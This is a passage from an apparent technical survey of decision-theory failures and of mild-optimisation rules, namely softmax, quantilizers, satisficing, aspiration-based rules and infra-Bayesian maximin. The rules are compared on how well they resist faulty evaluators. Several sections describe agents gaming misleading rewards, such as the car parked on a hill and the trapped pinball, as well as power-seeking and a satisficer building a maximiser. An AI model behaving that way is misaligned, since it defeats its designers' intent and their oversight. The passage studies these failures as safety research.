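Four estimates happen to suit ten actions, but they give an error of −0.42 with two actions and +0.43 with 100. An agent that always uses the same number of estimates will therefore be too pessimistic when it has few actions and too optimistic when it has many. Even when the average error is 0, the agent may still pick the wrong action.

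Bias can also help a learner. In a small test by Lan and colleagues, one move ended the game with a reward of 0, while the other led to eight actions with random rewards. When those rewards averaged slightly more than 0, ordinary Q-learning learned the right move fastest, because its overestimates led it to explore. Double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse policy. When the rewards averaged slightly less than 0, double Q-learning learned fastest.

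*Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) treats a similar balance as a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. The opponent adjusts the learner's rewards to minimise their total, and the resulting underestimates offset the learner's overestimates.

When the aim is to minimise harm, the equivalent agent keeps the highest of several estimates for each action and then picks the action whose highest estimate is lowest. Changing the signs in the formula shows that, under the same assumptions, ten actions again need about four estimates each. This applies to errors around a fixed true harm, and the floor at zero would change the numbers for actions that are nearly harmless.

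### What each failure requires

Whether an agent maximises or minimises matters less than what kind of problem it faces and how it makes its predictions. The failures have different requirements:

- *Misjudging an option the agent won't take* requires an agent that knows, or can nearly work out, its own action and uses this when it evaluates the alternatives.
- *Having no stable choice, or only a poor one,* requires payoffs that depend on what someone predicts the agent will do.
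- *The optimizer's curse* requires noisy estimates of at least two options.
- *Exploiting the evaluator* requires a large space of plans and an evaluator that badly misjudges some of them.
- *Steered forecasts* require a forecaster that gains or loses depending on which action the agent takes.

The table applies these conditions to five kinds of problem. In an ordinary choice under risk, the agent chooses once and the odds don't depend on what anyone expects it to do. In a standard Markov decision problem, the agent makes a series of choices, and each reward and new situation depends only on the current situation and action. The entries follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

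| Failure | Choice under risk | Markov decision problem | Newcomblike problem | Game | Forecast-based decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging an option the agent won't take | If it predicts itself | If it predicts itself | If it predicts itself | If it predicts itself | If it predicts itself |
| No stable choice, or a poor one | No | No | Often | If others anticipate its policy | If the forecast changes the outcome |
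| Optimizer's curse | If it estimates the odds | If it estimates the values | If it estimates the payoffs | If it estimates the payoffs | If the forecasts are noisy |
| Exploiting the evaluator | Rarely, with few options | If plans are long | Rarely, with few options | If the game is long | If there are many options |
| Steered forecasts | No | No | No | If a player supplies forecasts | If the forecaster has a stake |

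The condition in the first row concerns how the agent reasons, so it doesn't depend on the kind of problem. The agent in the cosmic-ray example, for instance, faced no predictor and no other player.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of Death in Damascus in which a CDT agent turns down a chance to survive because it ignores the link between its choice and Death's prediction. Death predicts the agent perfectly, and the agent values survival at $1,000,000. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Choosing a city by tossing the coin would give it a 50% chance of surviving. But the agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice, so it thinks one of the cities already offers at least a 50% chance, declines the coin and dies.

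*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* disputes the claim that Newcomblike problems are common in everyday life. For example, a shy job candidate might seem to face one, because the same temperament affects both how boldly they act and how the interviewer sees them. But the candidate can decide beforehand to be bold, which improves the interviewer's impression through ordinary cause and effect. The post argues that most supposed examples stop being Newcomblike once people take account of what they know about their own motives. This is less reassuring for software, because other programs can read its code or run copies of it.

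### A problem that punishes any given rule

Changing the decision rule can't make an agent safe from every problem. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct, for any decision theory XDT, a problem in which XDT does worse than some alternative. The agent may take one of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $2,000 if XDT forbids taking it, and nothing if XDT permits taking it. The agent knows all this.

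| XDT permits | Opaque box holds | An XDT agent gets | A different agent could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| only the opaque box | nothing | nothing | $1,000 |
| either box | nothing | $1,000 or nothing | $1,000 for certain |

In the last row, an XDT agent might choose well, but following XDT doesn't guarantee it. Adding an exception to XDT for this problem doesn't help, because the result is a new theory, and the recipe produces a new problem for it. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's initial beliefs, the contents of the box can depend on them too.

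The recipe depends only on which options a rule permits, so it works equally well against rules that minimise or choose at random. For a minimiser, the transparent box could become a known fee of $2,000, and the opaque box an unknown fee that is $1,000 if the rule forbids choosing it and $3,000 if the rule permits it. Whether the rule forbids or permits the unknown fee, an agent following some other rule would pay less, or at least be certain not to pay more.

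### Which problems count as fair

One could reply that some problems are unfair and shouldn't count. Someone could give $1,000,000 only to agents that follow EDT, but that wouldn't be evidence that EDT makes good decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best in every problem. They informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, because the predictor penalises anyone who takes two boxes, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional decision theory (FDT) seems to match or beat its rivals in all fair problems, provided that someone can define fairness precisely.

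Yudkowsky and Soares point out one obstacle. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Outcomes depend only on actions, but the problem still seems unfair to FDT, because an FDT agent always loses and other agents may not. The proper comparison would test a CDT agent against a copy of a CDT agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert problems this way in general.

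Skalse's problem is hard to exclude for the same reason. Whoever fills the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends, but not which theory the agent follows. Every agent faces the same boxes and gets the same amount from a given box.

Skalse considers the reply that XDT agents and other agents still face different problems because they have different beliefs. Agents that know which theory they follow can disagree about what each choice would indicate about the boxes. If agents must share the same beliefs to face the same problem, the comparison fails. But that requirement would also rule out some comparisons between EDT and CDT in Newcomb's problem, since agents that know their own theory could predict their choices and infer what the opaque box contains.

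Another reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000 if it does, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But an agent with a different theory is right to take the opaque box, so the rational choice seems to depend on which theory an agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory* tries to replace fairness with a condition called "regret-free". A problem is regret-free, roughly, if an argmax agent would never have done better in it by having false beliefs about the world. This excludes the post's shiny-box problem but allows the version in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing. However, the condition protects only argmax, since other theories can still face problems designed against them. If each agent could apply the condition to itself, a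 simple agent could dismiss reasonable games as unfair.

Critics doubt that any definition of a fair problem could settle which theory is best. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't defined the class of fair problems or explained why it matters. He also thinks their argument is circular, because defenders of CDT and EDT disagree with them about how to calculate expected utility. Schwarz makes a similar point in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends on box contents that the agent can't control.

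MacAskill's own counterexample to FDT is a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box, and the right box costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one. FDT recommends taking the left box, since an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb in it and saves $100. MacAskill considers this absurd, because the agent can see the bomb.

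Demski replied that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that a policy should be judged by its expected utility before they enter it. By that standard, taking the left box is the better policy. The same standard suggests that XDT makes no mistake in Skalse's problem, since no other recommendation would bring its followers more than $1,000. This standard defines doing well more precisely, but MacAskill rejects it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse.

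### Whether capable agents keep such weaknesses

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) proposes that even a superintelligent system can have weaknesses like these, which he calls Achilles heels. Such a weakness can come from design or training and persists over time. It causes plainly bad decisions in unusual situations but does little or no harm in ordinary ones. Evidence that developers could rarely or never build a highly capable system with an Achilles heel would refute the hypothesis.

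In one of his examples, a reliable predictor offers the agent a choice between two boxes. The predictor puts a $1 loss in the box it expects the agent to take and a $3 gain in the other. A CDT agent that treats the contents as independent of its choice values at least one box at $1 or more, so it agrees to play. It loses $1 and agrees to play again. The agent could still be excellent at everything else, and it might never be offered this game.

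This makes the hypothesis plausible for rare problems, because an agent that succeeds elsewhere gets little practice with them. It is less plausible for the optimizer's curse, which causes losses in ordinary choices and so gives agents and designers many chances to notice it. Casper argues from a survey of thought experiments and didn't test whether any trained system has these weaknesses.

He also gives reasons why they might not last. An agent that foresees a problem could rewrite its code or build a successor without the weakness. It could also learn about the weakness by reading papers on decision theory. And real systems may not follow any single decision theory consistently.

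Self-repair has limits, though. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that a CDT agent would see no reason to fix its response to predictions based on its earlier code. Competition may not remove the weakness either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* argues that there is no clear selection pressure against CDT, partly because a CDT agent can commit in advance to one-boxing in the Newcomblike problems it expects. Such an agent could do well in every situation it had prepared for and still lose in one it hadn't foreseen.

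## Decision rules that soften or replace the maximum

No decision rule does well in every problem, but a designer can look for one that avoids the failures an agent is likely to meet. Researchers have studied four main substitutes for argmax. Softmax gives every action some chance of being chosen, with better actions more likely. Quantilizers pick at random from the top fraction of actions a trusted source might take. Satisficing rules stop searching once they find an action that meets a target, and maximin rules choose the action whose worst plausible outcome is best.

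### Softmax

Softmax gives every action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. If $v(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)/T}}.$$

How closely softmax resembles argmax depends on the number of options as well as the temperature. At temperature 1, an action that leads its only rival by 10 has odds of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. But if a million other actions each score 10 less, the agent takes the best one only about 2% of the time. To have an even chance of being chosen, the best action needs a lead of about 13.8 over a million equally scored rivals, or about 46 over 10²⁰.

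Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, justify the rule by a limit on how much information an agent can process. Their agent starts with a prior distribution $Q(a)$ over which action is best, and moving away from it takes effort. KL divergence measures how far it moves. Suppose the agent pays $T$ for each unit of divergence, so that it maximises

$$\sum_a P(a)\,U(a) \;-\; T\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

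The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so the marginal gain is the same number $\lambda$ for every action:

$$U(a) - T\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} - T = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(a) \propto Q(a)\,e^{U(a)/T}.$$

If the prior is uniform, this formula is softmax. The same formula applies to an agent that has a fixed limit on the divergence instead of a penalty for it, with $T$ set so that the divergence equals the limit.

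The agent can follow this rule without scoring every action. It draws a candidate from the prior and accepts it with probability $e^{(U(a)-U^*)/T}$, where $U^*$ is the highest possible utility. If it rejects the candidate, it draws another. Ortega and colleagues illustrate such a search with a million policies whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. At temperature 0.02, the agent inspects about 100 policies and gets an average utility of 0.98. Halving the temperature doubles the number of policies it inspects and raises the average to 0.99. It would inspect the same number if there were a billion policies spread in the same way.

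Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so probabilities conditional on any action are defined. It also lets an agent correct a false belief about an action by occasionally taking it. At temperature 1, an agent that values the $5 bill at 5 and the $10 bill at 0 takes the $10 bill about once in 149 choices. Once it has learned that the $10 bill is worth 10, it takes that bill 99.3% of the time.

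Softmax can even help in the cosmic-ray example, where the agent valued the ten at two cents because only a damaged agent was likely to take it. At temperature 1, a working softmax agent with that belief still takes the ten about 0.7% of the time, thousands of times more often than damage would make it. If the agent knows this about itself, taking the ten is no longer a sign of damage, and its estimate of the ten's value rises to almost $10. But at temperature 0.25, a working agent takes the ten less often than a damaged one, and the agent can still value the ten at about five cents.

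Giving every action a positive probability doesn't help in Newcomb's problem. In Bell and colleagues' version, two-boxing is always worth 5 more than one-boxing, so a softmax agent at temperature 1 one-boxes only 0.7% of the time. It averages 5.03, while an agent that always one-boxes would get 10.

Softmax also offers little protection against a faulty evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a world with two places. One has a true reward slightly below 1. The other has a true reward of 0, but a fault makes it look like exactly 1. Only one action leads to the good place, and all the others lead to the faulty one. With 100 actions whose scores are almost equal, a softmax agent goes to the good place about 1% of the time.

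In the diamond planner example, one plan in a trillion scored a million although it was worthless, while the best real plan scored 1,000. A softmax agent needs a temperature of about 36,000 to keep the chance of picking a misjudged plan below one half. At that temperature, it is only 3% more likely to pick the best real plan than any given plan that scores 0.

Softmax reduces the disappointment from the optimizer's curse, but mainly by choosing worse options. In the earlier example with 100 options, argmax's pick had an estimate of 3.55 and a true value of 1.77, on average. With softmax at temperature 1, the average estimate is a little under 2 and the average true value a little under 1.

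### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, $D$, that the designer trusts, such as a record of what people did in similar situations. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of $D$, and picks at random from that part. With $q = 0.1$, it does what people did in the highest-scoring 10% of cases. Jessica Taylor proposed the rule while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

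Each action above the cut-off gets probability $D(a)/q$ and each action below it gets 0. An action on the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than $D(a)/q$. So $P(a) \leq D(a)/q$ for every action. Now let $c(a) \geq 0$ be any cost that the score leaves out. Then

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, and the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. If the diamond planner's trusted distribution picks plans at random, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of picking a misjudged plan. Best-of-n selection has a similar bound. It can select an answer only if the model wrote it in one of its $n$ attempts, so the expected harm is at most $n$ times that of a single answer.

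No rule that guarantees this limit for every possible cost gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A rule that gave some action a probability above $D(a)/q$ would exceed the limit if the whole cost fell on that action. Among the rules that stay within the limit, a quantilizer scores highest because it gives the top actions as much probability as the limit allows.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes it possible to compare the rules. A model has three possible answers to a prompt:

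| Answer | Usual probability | Score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The third answer is the worst, but it has the highest score because of a feature that the evaluator wrongly rewards. Applying each rule to these numbers gives:

| Rule | Chance of the third answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
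| Usual behaviour | 2% | 0.74 |
| Argmax | 100% | 0.40 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 49% | 0.62 |
| Softmax weighted by usual probability, temperature 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.5$ | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.02$ | 100% | 0.40 |

The rules that account for how common each answer is do best, unless the quantilizer keeps so little of the distribution that only the bad answer remains.

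Most work on trained models limits drift from a trusted distribution with a penalty instead of a cut-off. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reviews two of these penalties. A KL penalty leads to the weighted softmax in the table, so $P(a)/D(a)$ grows exponentially with the score. If a plan that scores 1,000 becomes twice as likely relative to a plan that scores 0, one that scores a million becomes $2^{1000}$ times as likely. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a χ² penalty, which is based on squared differences. For a single choice, this makes the ratio grow linearly with the score, so the million-point plan becomes only about 1,000 times as likely. A quantilizer caps the ratio at $1/q$ however high the score is.

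The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats limits on drift as a central defence, but argues that they must be combined with better rewards. Weaker optimisation doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable, and even an improved reward can fail under very strong optimisation.

### When the trusted distribution isn't good enough

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. He splits an action's true value into its score and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least $-k$ over people's actions. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus $k/q$.

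Suppose people's actions have an average score of 10, the best half average 14, the best tenth average 20, and $k$ is 1. Copying people then guarantees 10 − 1 = 9. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ guarantees 14 − 2 = 12, and one with $q = 0.1$ guarantees 20 − 10 = 10. If all actions had the same score, a quantilizer would gain nothing, and copying would be best.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be a large gain. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden gain of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. These average 0, so people do no net harm. But a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might keep exactly the half with the loss. If hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only copying people gives any guarantee. If only the gains are unlimited, either copying or maximising gives the best guarantee.

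In *When to use quantilization*, Carey thinks that unlimited gains and losses are the realistic assumption for a fully general autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects. He leaves open whether quantilizers are suitable for narrower tasks. He also points out that rewarding an agent for common actions isn't enough if the agent then takes the argmax of the combined score, because it tends to settle on one action, whose hidden loss may have no limit.

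Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but was scored on moving right, and a maximising agent parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers.

Quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but somewhat worse than plain copying in the car and pinball tasks. In the hopping robot task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than copying. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the results don't match the theory closely. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule.

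Designers also have to choose $q$. *MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that exploit their rewards over several steps, lists the difficulty of judging what counts as good enough as a weakness of quantilizers. The choice of $D$ matters at least as much. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies quantilizers, among other rules, with a $D$ that gives every outcome the same probability and so contains no information about what people consider normal. If most of the outcomes on the list require the agent to gain power, a random draw from the top of the list will often require it too.

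### Many choices in a row

The bound applies to a single choice and can weaken quickly when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. Suppose $D$ picks one of two options by a fair coin at every step. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ keeps only the option with the higher score, so it is equivalent to an argmax rule. After 20 steps it is certain to have followed one particular sequence, which $D$ would produce about once in a million times.

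If the harms from the steps are separate and add up, the total is still at most twice what $D$ would cause. But some harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, 20 trades might each be ordinary but together crash a market, and then the bound is $2^{20}$ times what $D$ would cause.

The agent could instead quantilize once over whole plans, which restores the bound of $1/q$. The designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, and the score improves less because the improvement is spread over many steps. As a compromise, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that the hidden harm is a sum of penalties for the situations an agent passes through. It gives an algorithm that finds the best policy under that assumption in a reasonable time and is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary maximising. The result doesn't cover harm that depends on the whole sequence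 of situations.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for a satisfactory result instead of the best one. A simple satisficer takes the first option it expects to meet a target. It has no reason to keep searching for plans with extreme scores, so it is less likely to find plans that its evaluator mistakenly scores too highly.

The target has to suit the problem, however. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a rule for repeated choices that multiplies each action's share of past choices by how far its average result is above or below the target, and takes the action with the highest product. Suppose the agent has tried both the $5 and the $10 bill:

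- With a target of $7, only the ten is above the target, so the agent settles on it.
- With a target of $4, both are above it. If the agent has taken the five 90% of the time, the products are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the five and 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 for the ten, so it keeps taking the five.
- With a target of $12, both are below it. The product is closer to 0 for an action the agent has rarely taken, so it keeps switching, and takes the five about 22% of the time indefinitely.

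The paper reports the same problem in its own tests, where exploration doesn't settle if the target is too high. It also cites a proof that total expected loss stays finite under certain conditions and examines agents that adjust the target based on what they observe.

A more serious objection is that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If an agent's target is an expected 100 diamonds, it could meet that target by building a machine that makes as many diamonds as possible, and the rule does not penalise doing so. MIRI raises this objection and argues that a quantilizer can avoid it. If people in the trusted distribution almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer will do so at most $1/q$ times as often as they do.

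The wording of the target also matters. If the agent must maximize the probability of having at least 100 diamonds, the rule is an argmax again. An agent that has already made 100 diamonds might use every available resource to check and guard them, since each extra precaution makes success slightly more certain.

### Aiming at a range

Jobst Heitzig's research programme tries to build agents that meet their goals without maximising anything. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024), which he co-wrote, describes an agent whose goal is to bring an expected total into a given range, called an aspiration. The range can have an upper limit, so the agent can overshoot as well as fall short.

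With one quantity to control, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Before acting, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation.
2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
3. If the candidate would take the expected total out of the range, the agent mixes it with another action that errs in the opposite direction.
4. After acting, it sets a new aspiration for the situation it is now in.

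If the agent aims at 6 diamonds, and the candidate brings 10 while the other action brings 0, the agent takes the candidate with 60% probability. For step 4, suppose an action could lead to totals between 0 and 20, and the agent aims at 5, a quarter of the way up. The action is equally likely to lead to a situation where totals from 0 to 10 are possible or to one where totals from 0 to 30 are possible. The agent then aims at 2.5 in the first and 7.5 in the second, which average 5.

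The method can also handle several quantities at once without combining them into one score. For example, a shopper could aim to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, but the method assumes a known, finite model in which no situation occurs twice. Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with learning agents look promising for a single quantity.

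The free choice in step 2 leaves room for safety criteria, such as staying close to how people behave or avoiding situations from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether by fault or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against minimising such criteria outright, because that would bring back the problems of optimisation. They suggest choosing at random, with safer actions more likely, using the softmax formula with the sign changed.

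The guarantee covers only the expected total. An agent that aims at 10 could meet its goal by getting 0 or 20 with equal probability, unless the designer also limits the variation. The agent must also find the highest and lowest reachable totals, so its planner still has to maximise. If an evaluator's mistake makes the range look like 0 to 20 when it is really 0 to 10, an agent that aims at 5 may end up with only 2.5. This failure is much milder than carrying out the plan with the highest score, but there is no general limit on the harm like the quantilizer's $1/q$.

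### Maximin and infra-Bayesianism

A maximin rule picks the policy with the best worst case over a set $C$ of probability distributions:

$$\underset{\pi}{\arg\max}\; \min_{\mu \in C}\; E_\mu[U \mid \pi].$$

Choosing the action with the highest guaranteed value, instead of the highest average, is still an argmax. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning on this rule. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of a world that produces an endless series of bits. An agent might notice that every second bit is 0 but have no idea about the rest. An ordinary Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the remaining bits, which may follow a pattern too complex for any of its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain every distribution in which every second bit is 0, with no restriction on the others. The agent assigns probabilities to several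 such hypotheses and learns which of them hold.

Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of an unmodelled part of the world. An agent can't fully predict something that predicts it, so the agent's hypotheses won't include an exact description of the predictor. She argues that her theory formalizes updateless decision theory for a large class of problems.

Infra-Bayesianism works partly by changing how agents update their beliefs. If an agent updates each distribution in its set separately, it may abandon a policy it had good reason to adopt. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore still counts the value of the possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

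Suppose a predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, an agent that follows EDT or CDT refuses, because paying can now only lose money. The infra-Bayesian agent still counts the tails outcome, so it values a policy of paying at 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,950 and a policy of refusing at $0. It therefore pays.

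*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested a simple agent of this kind on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor reads the policy with accuracy $\alpha$ and the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the expected payoff is

$$p\,(20\alpha - 11) + 11 - 10\alpha.$$

One-boxing is therefore better when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent one-boxed in those cases. But the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to be pessimistic about. It succeeded because it compared policies, and an ordinary argmax over policies would have done equally well.

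### What pessimism costs

The same researchers gave their agent two slot machines whose chances of paying could change every round. The first paid between 30% and 70% of the time, and the second between 40% and 80%. The agent always played the second, which guaranteed it an average of at least 0.4 a round. It would have done so even if the first had paid more in every round so far, because someone might be making the first machine look attractive in order to exploit the agent. If nobody is doing that, the agent may give up as much as 0.3 a round.

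In another test, one machine paid 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine also had a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The table gives the median total loss compared with an agent that knew everything. The Bayesian agents always took the action with the highest expected value.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
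| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism prevented a large loss when the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. But in mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent lost about a hundred times as much as a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

Pessimism can also help with the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example, option A had an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and option B had an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2. Argmax picked B, although A was better in expectation. An agent that subtracts one standard error from each estimate gets 1.5 for A and 1 for B, and picks A.

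How the agent values an untried action depends on what its hypotheses cover. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of one recommended action and leave all the others open. The agent gives an open action the worst possible value, so it never has to divide 0 by 0. If a hypothesis predicts $10 for taking the ten and leaves the five open, the agent takes the ten. But if its only hypothesis predicts $5 for taking the five and leaves the ten open, the agent values the ten at nothing and never tries it.

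A learner therefore needs a reason to try hypotheses under which it would do better. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on how much an agent loses while it learns which set of distributions applies. In one class of problems, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards 0. The paper leaves open when such an algorithm can run efficiently.

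### The rules compared

The next table shows how each rule handles the main failures. Its entries follow from the definitions and examples above, and "maximin" means an infra-Bayesian agent that compares whole policies. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so every action has a defined value, but that doesn't change what a predictor puts in the opaque box. The first three rules could also one-box if a designer applied them to policies instead of single actions. Softmax can prevent a forecaster from steering the choice only if the decision maker divides each score by the action's probability, as Chen and colleagues require.

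| | Softmax | Quantilizer | Aspiration-based rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined value of an untaken action | Cured | Remains below the cut-off | Remains for actions it never takes | Replaced by the worst case |
| False low value that nobody tests | Cured if the temperature is high enough | Remains below the cut-off | Can remain once the agent meets its target | Can get worse |
| Loss in Newcomb's problem | Remains | Remains | Remains | Cured by comparing policies |
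| Optimizer's curse | Smaller, but with worse choices | Smaller | Smaller if the target is modest | Smaller, or reversed |
| Exploited evaluator | Remains unless choices are nearly random | At most 1/*q* times the trusted rate | Less likely, with no fixed limit | Cured if some model in the set predicts the harm |
| Steered forecasts | Cured with reweighted scores | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Main cost | Sometimes takes bad actions | Needs a trusted distribution | Gives up gains beyond the target | Gives up good risks |
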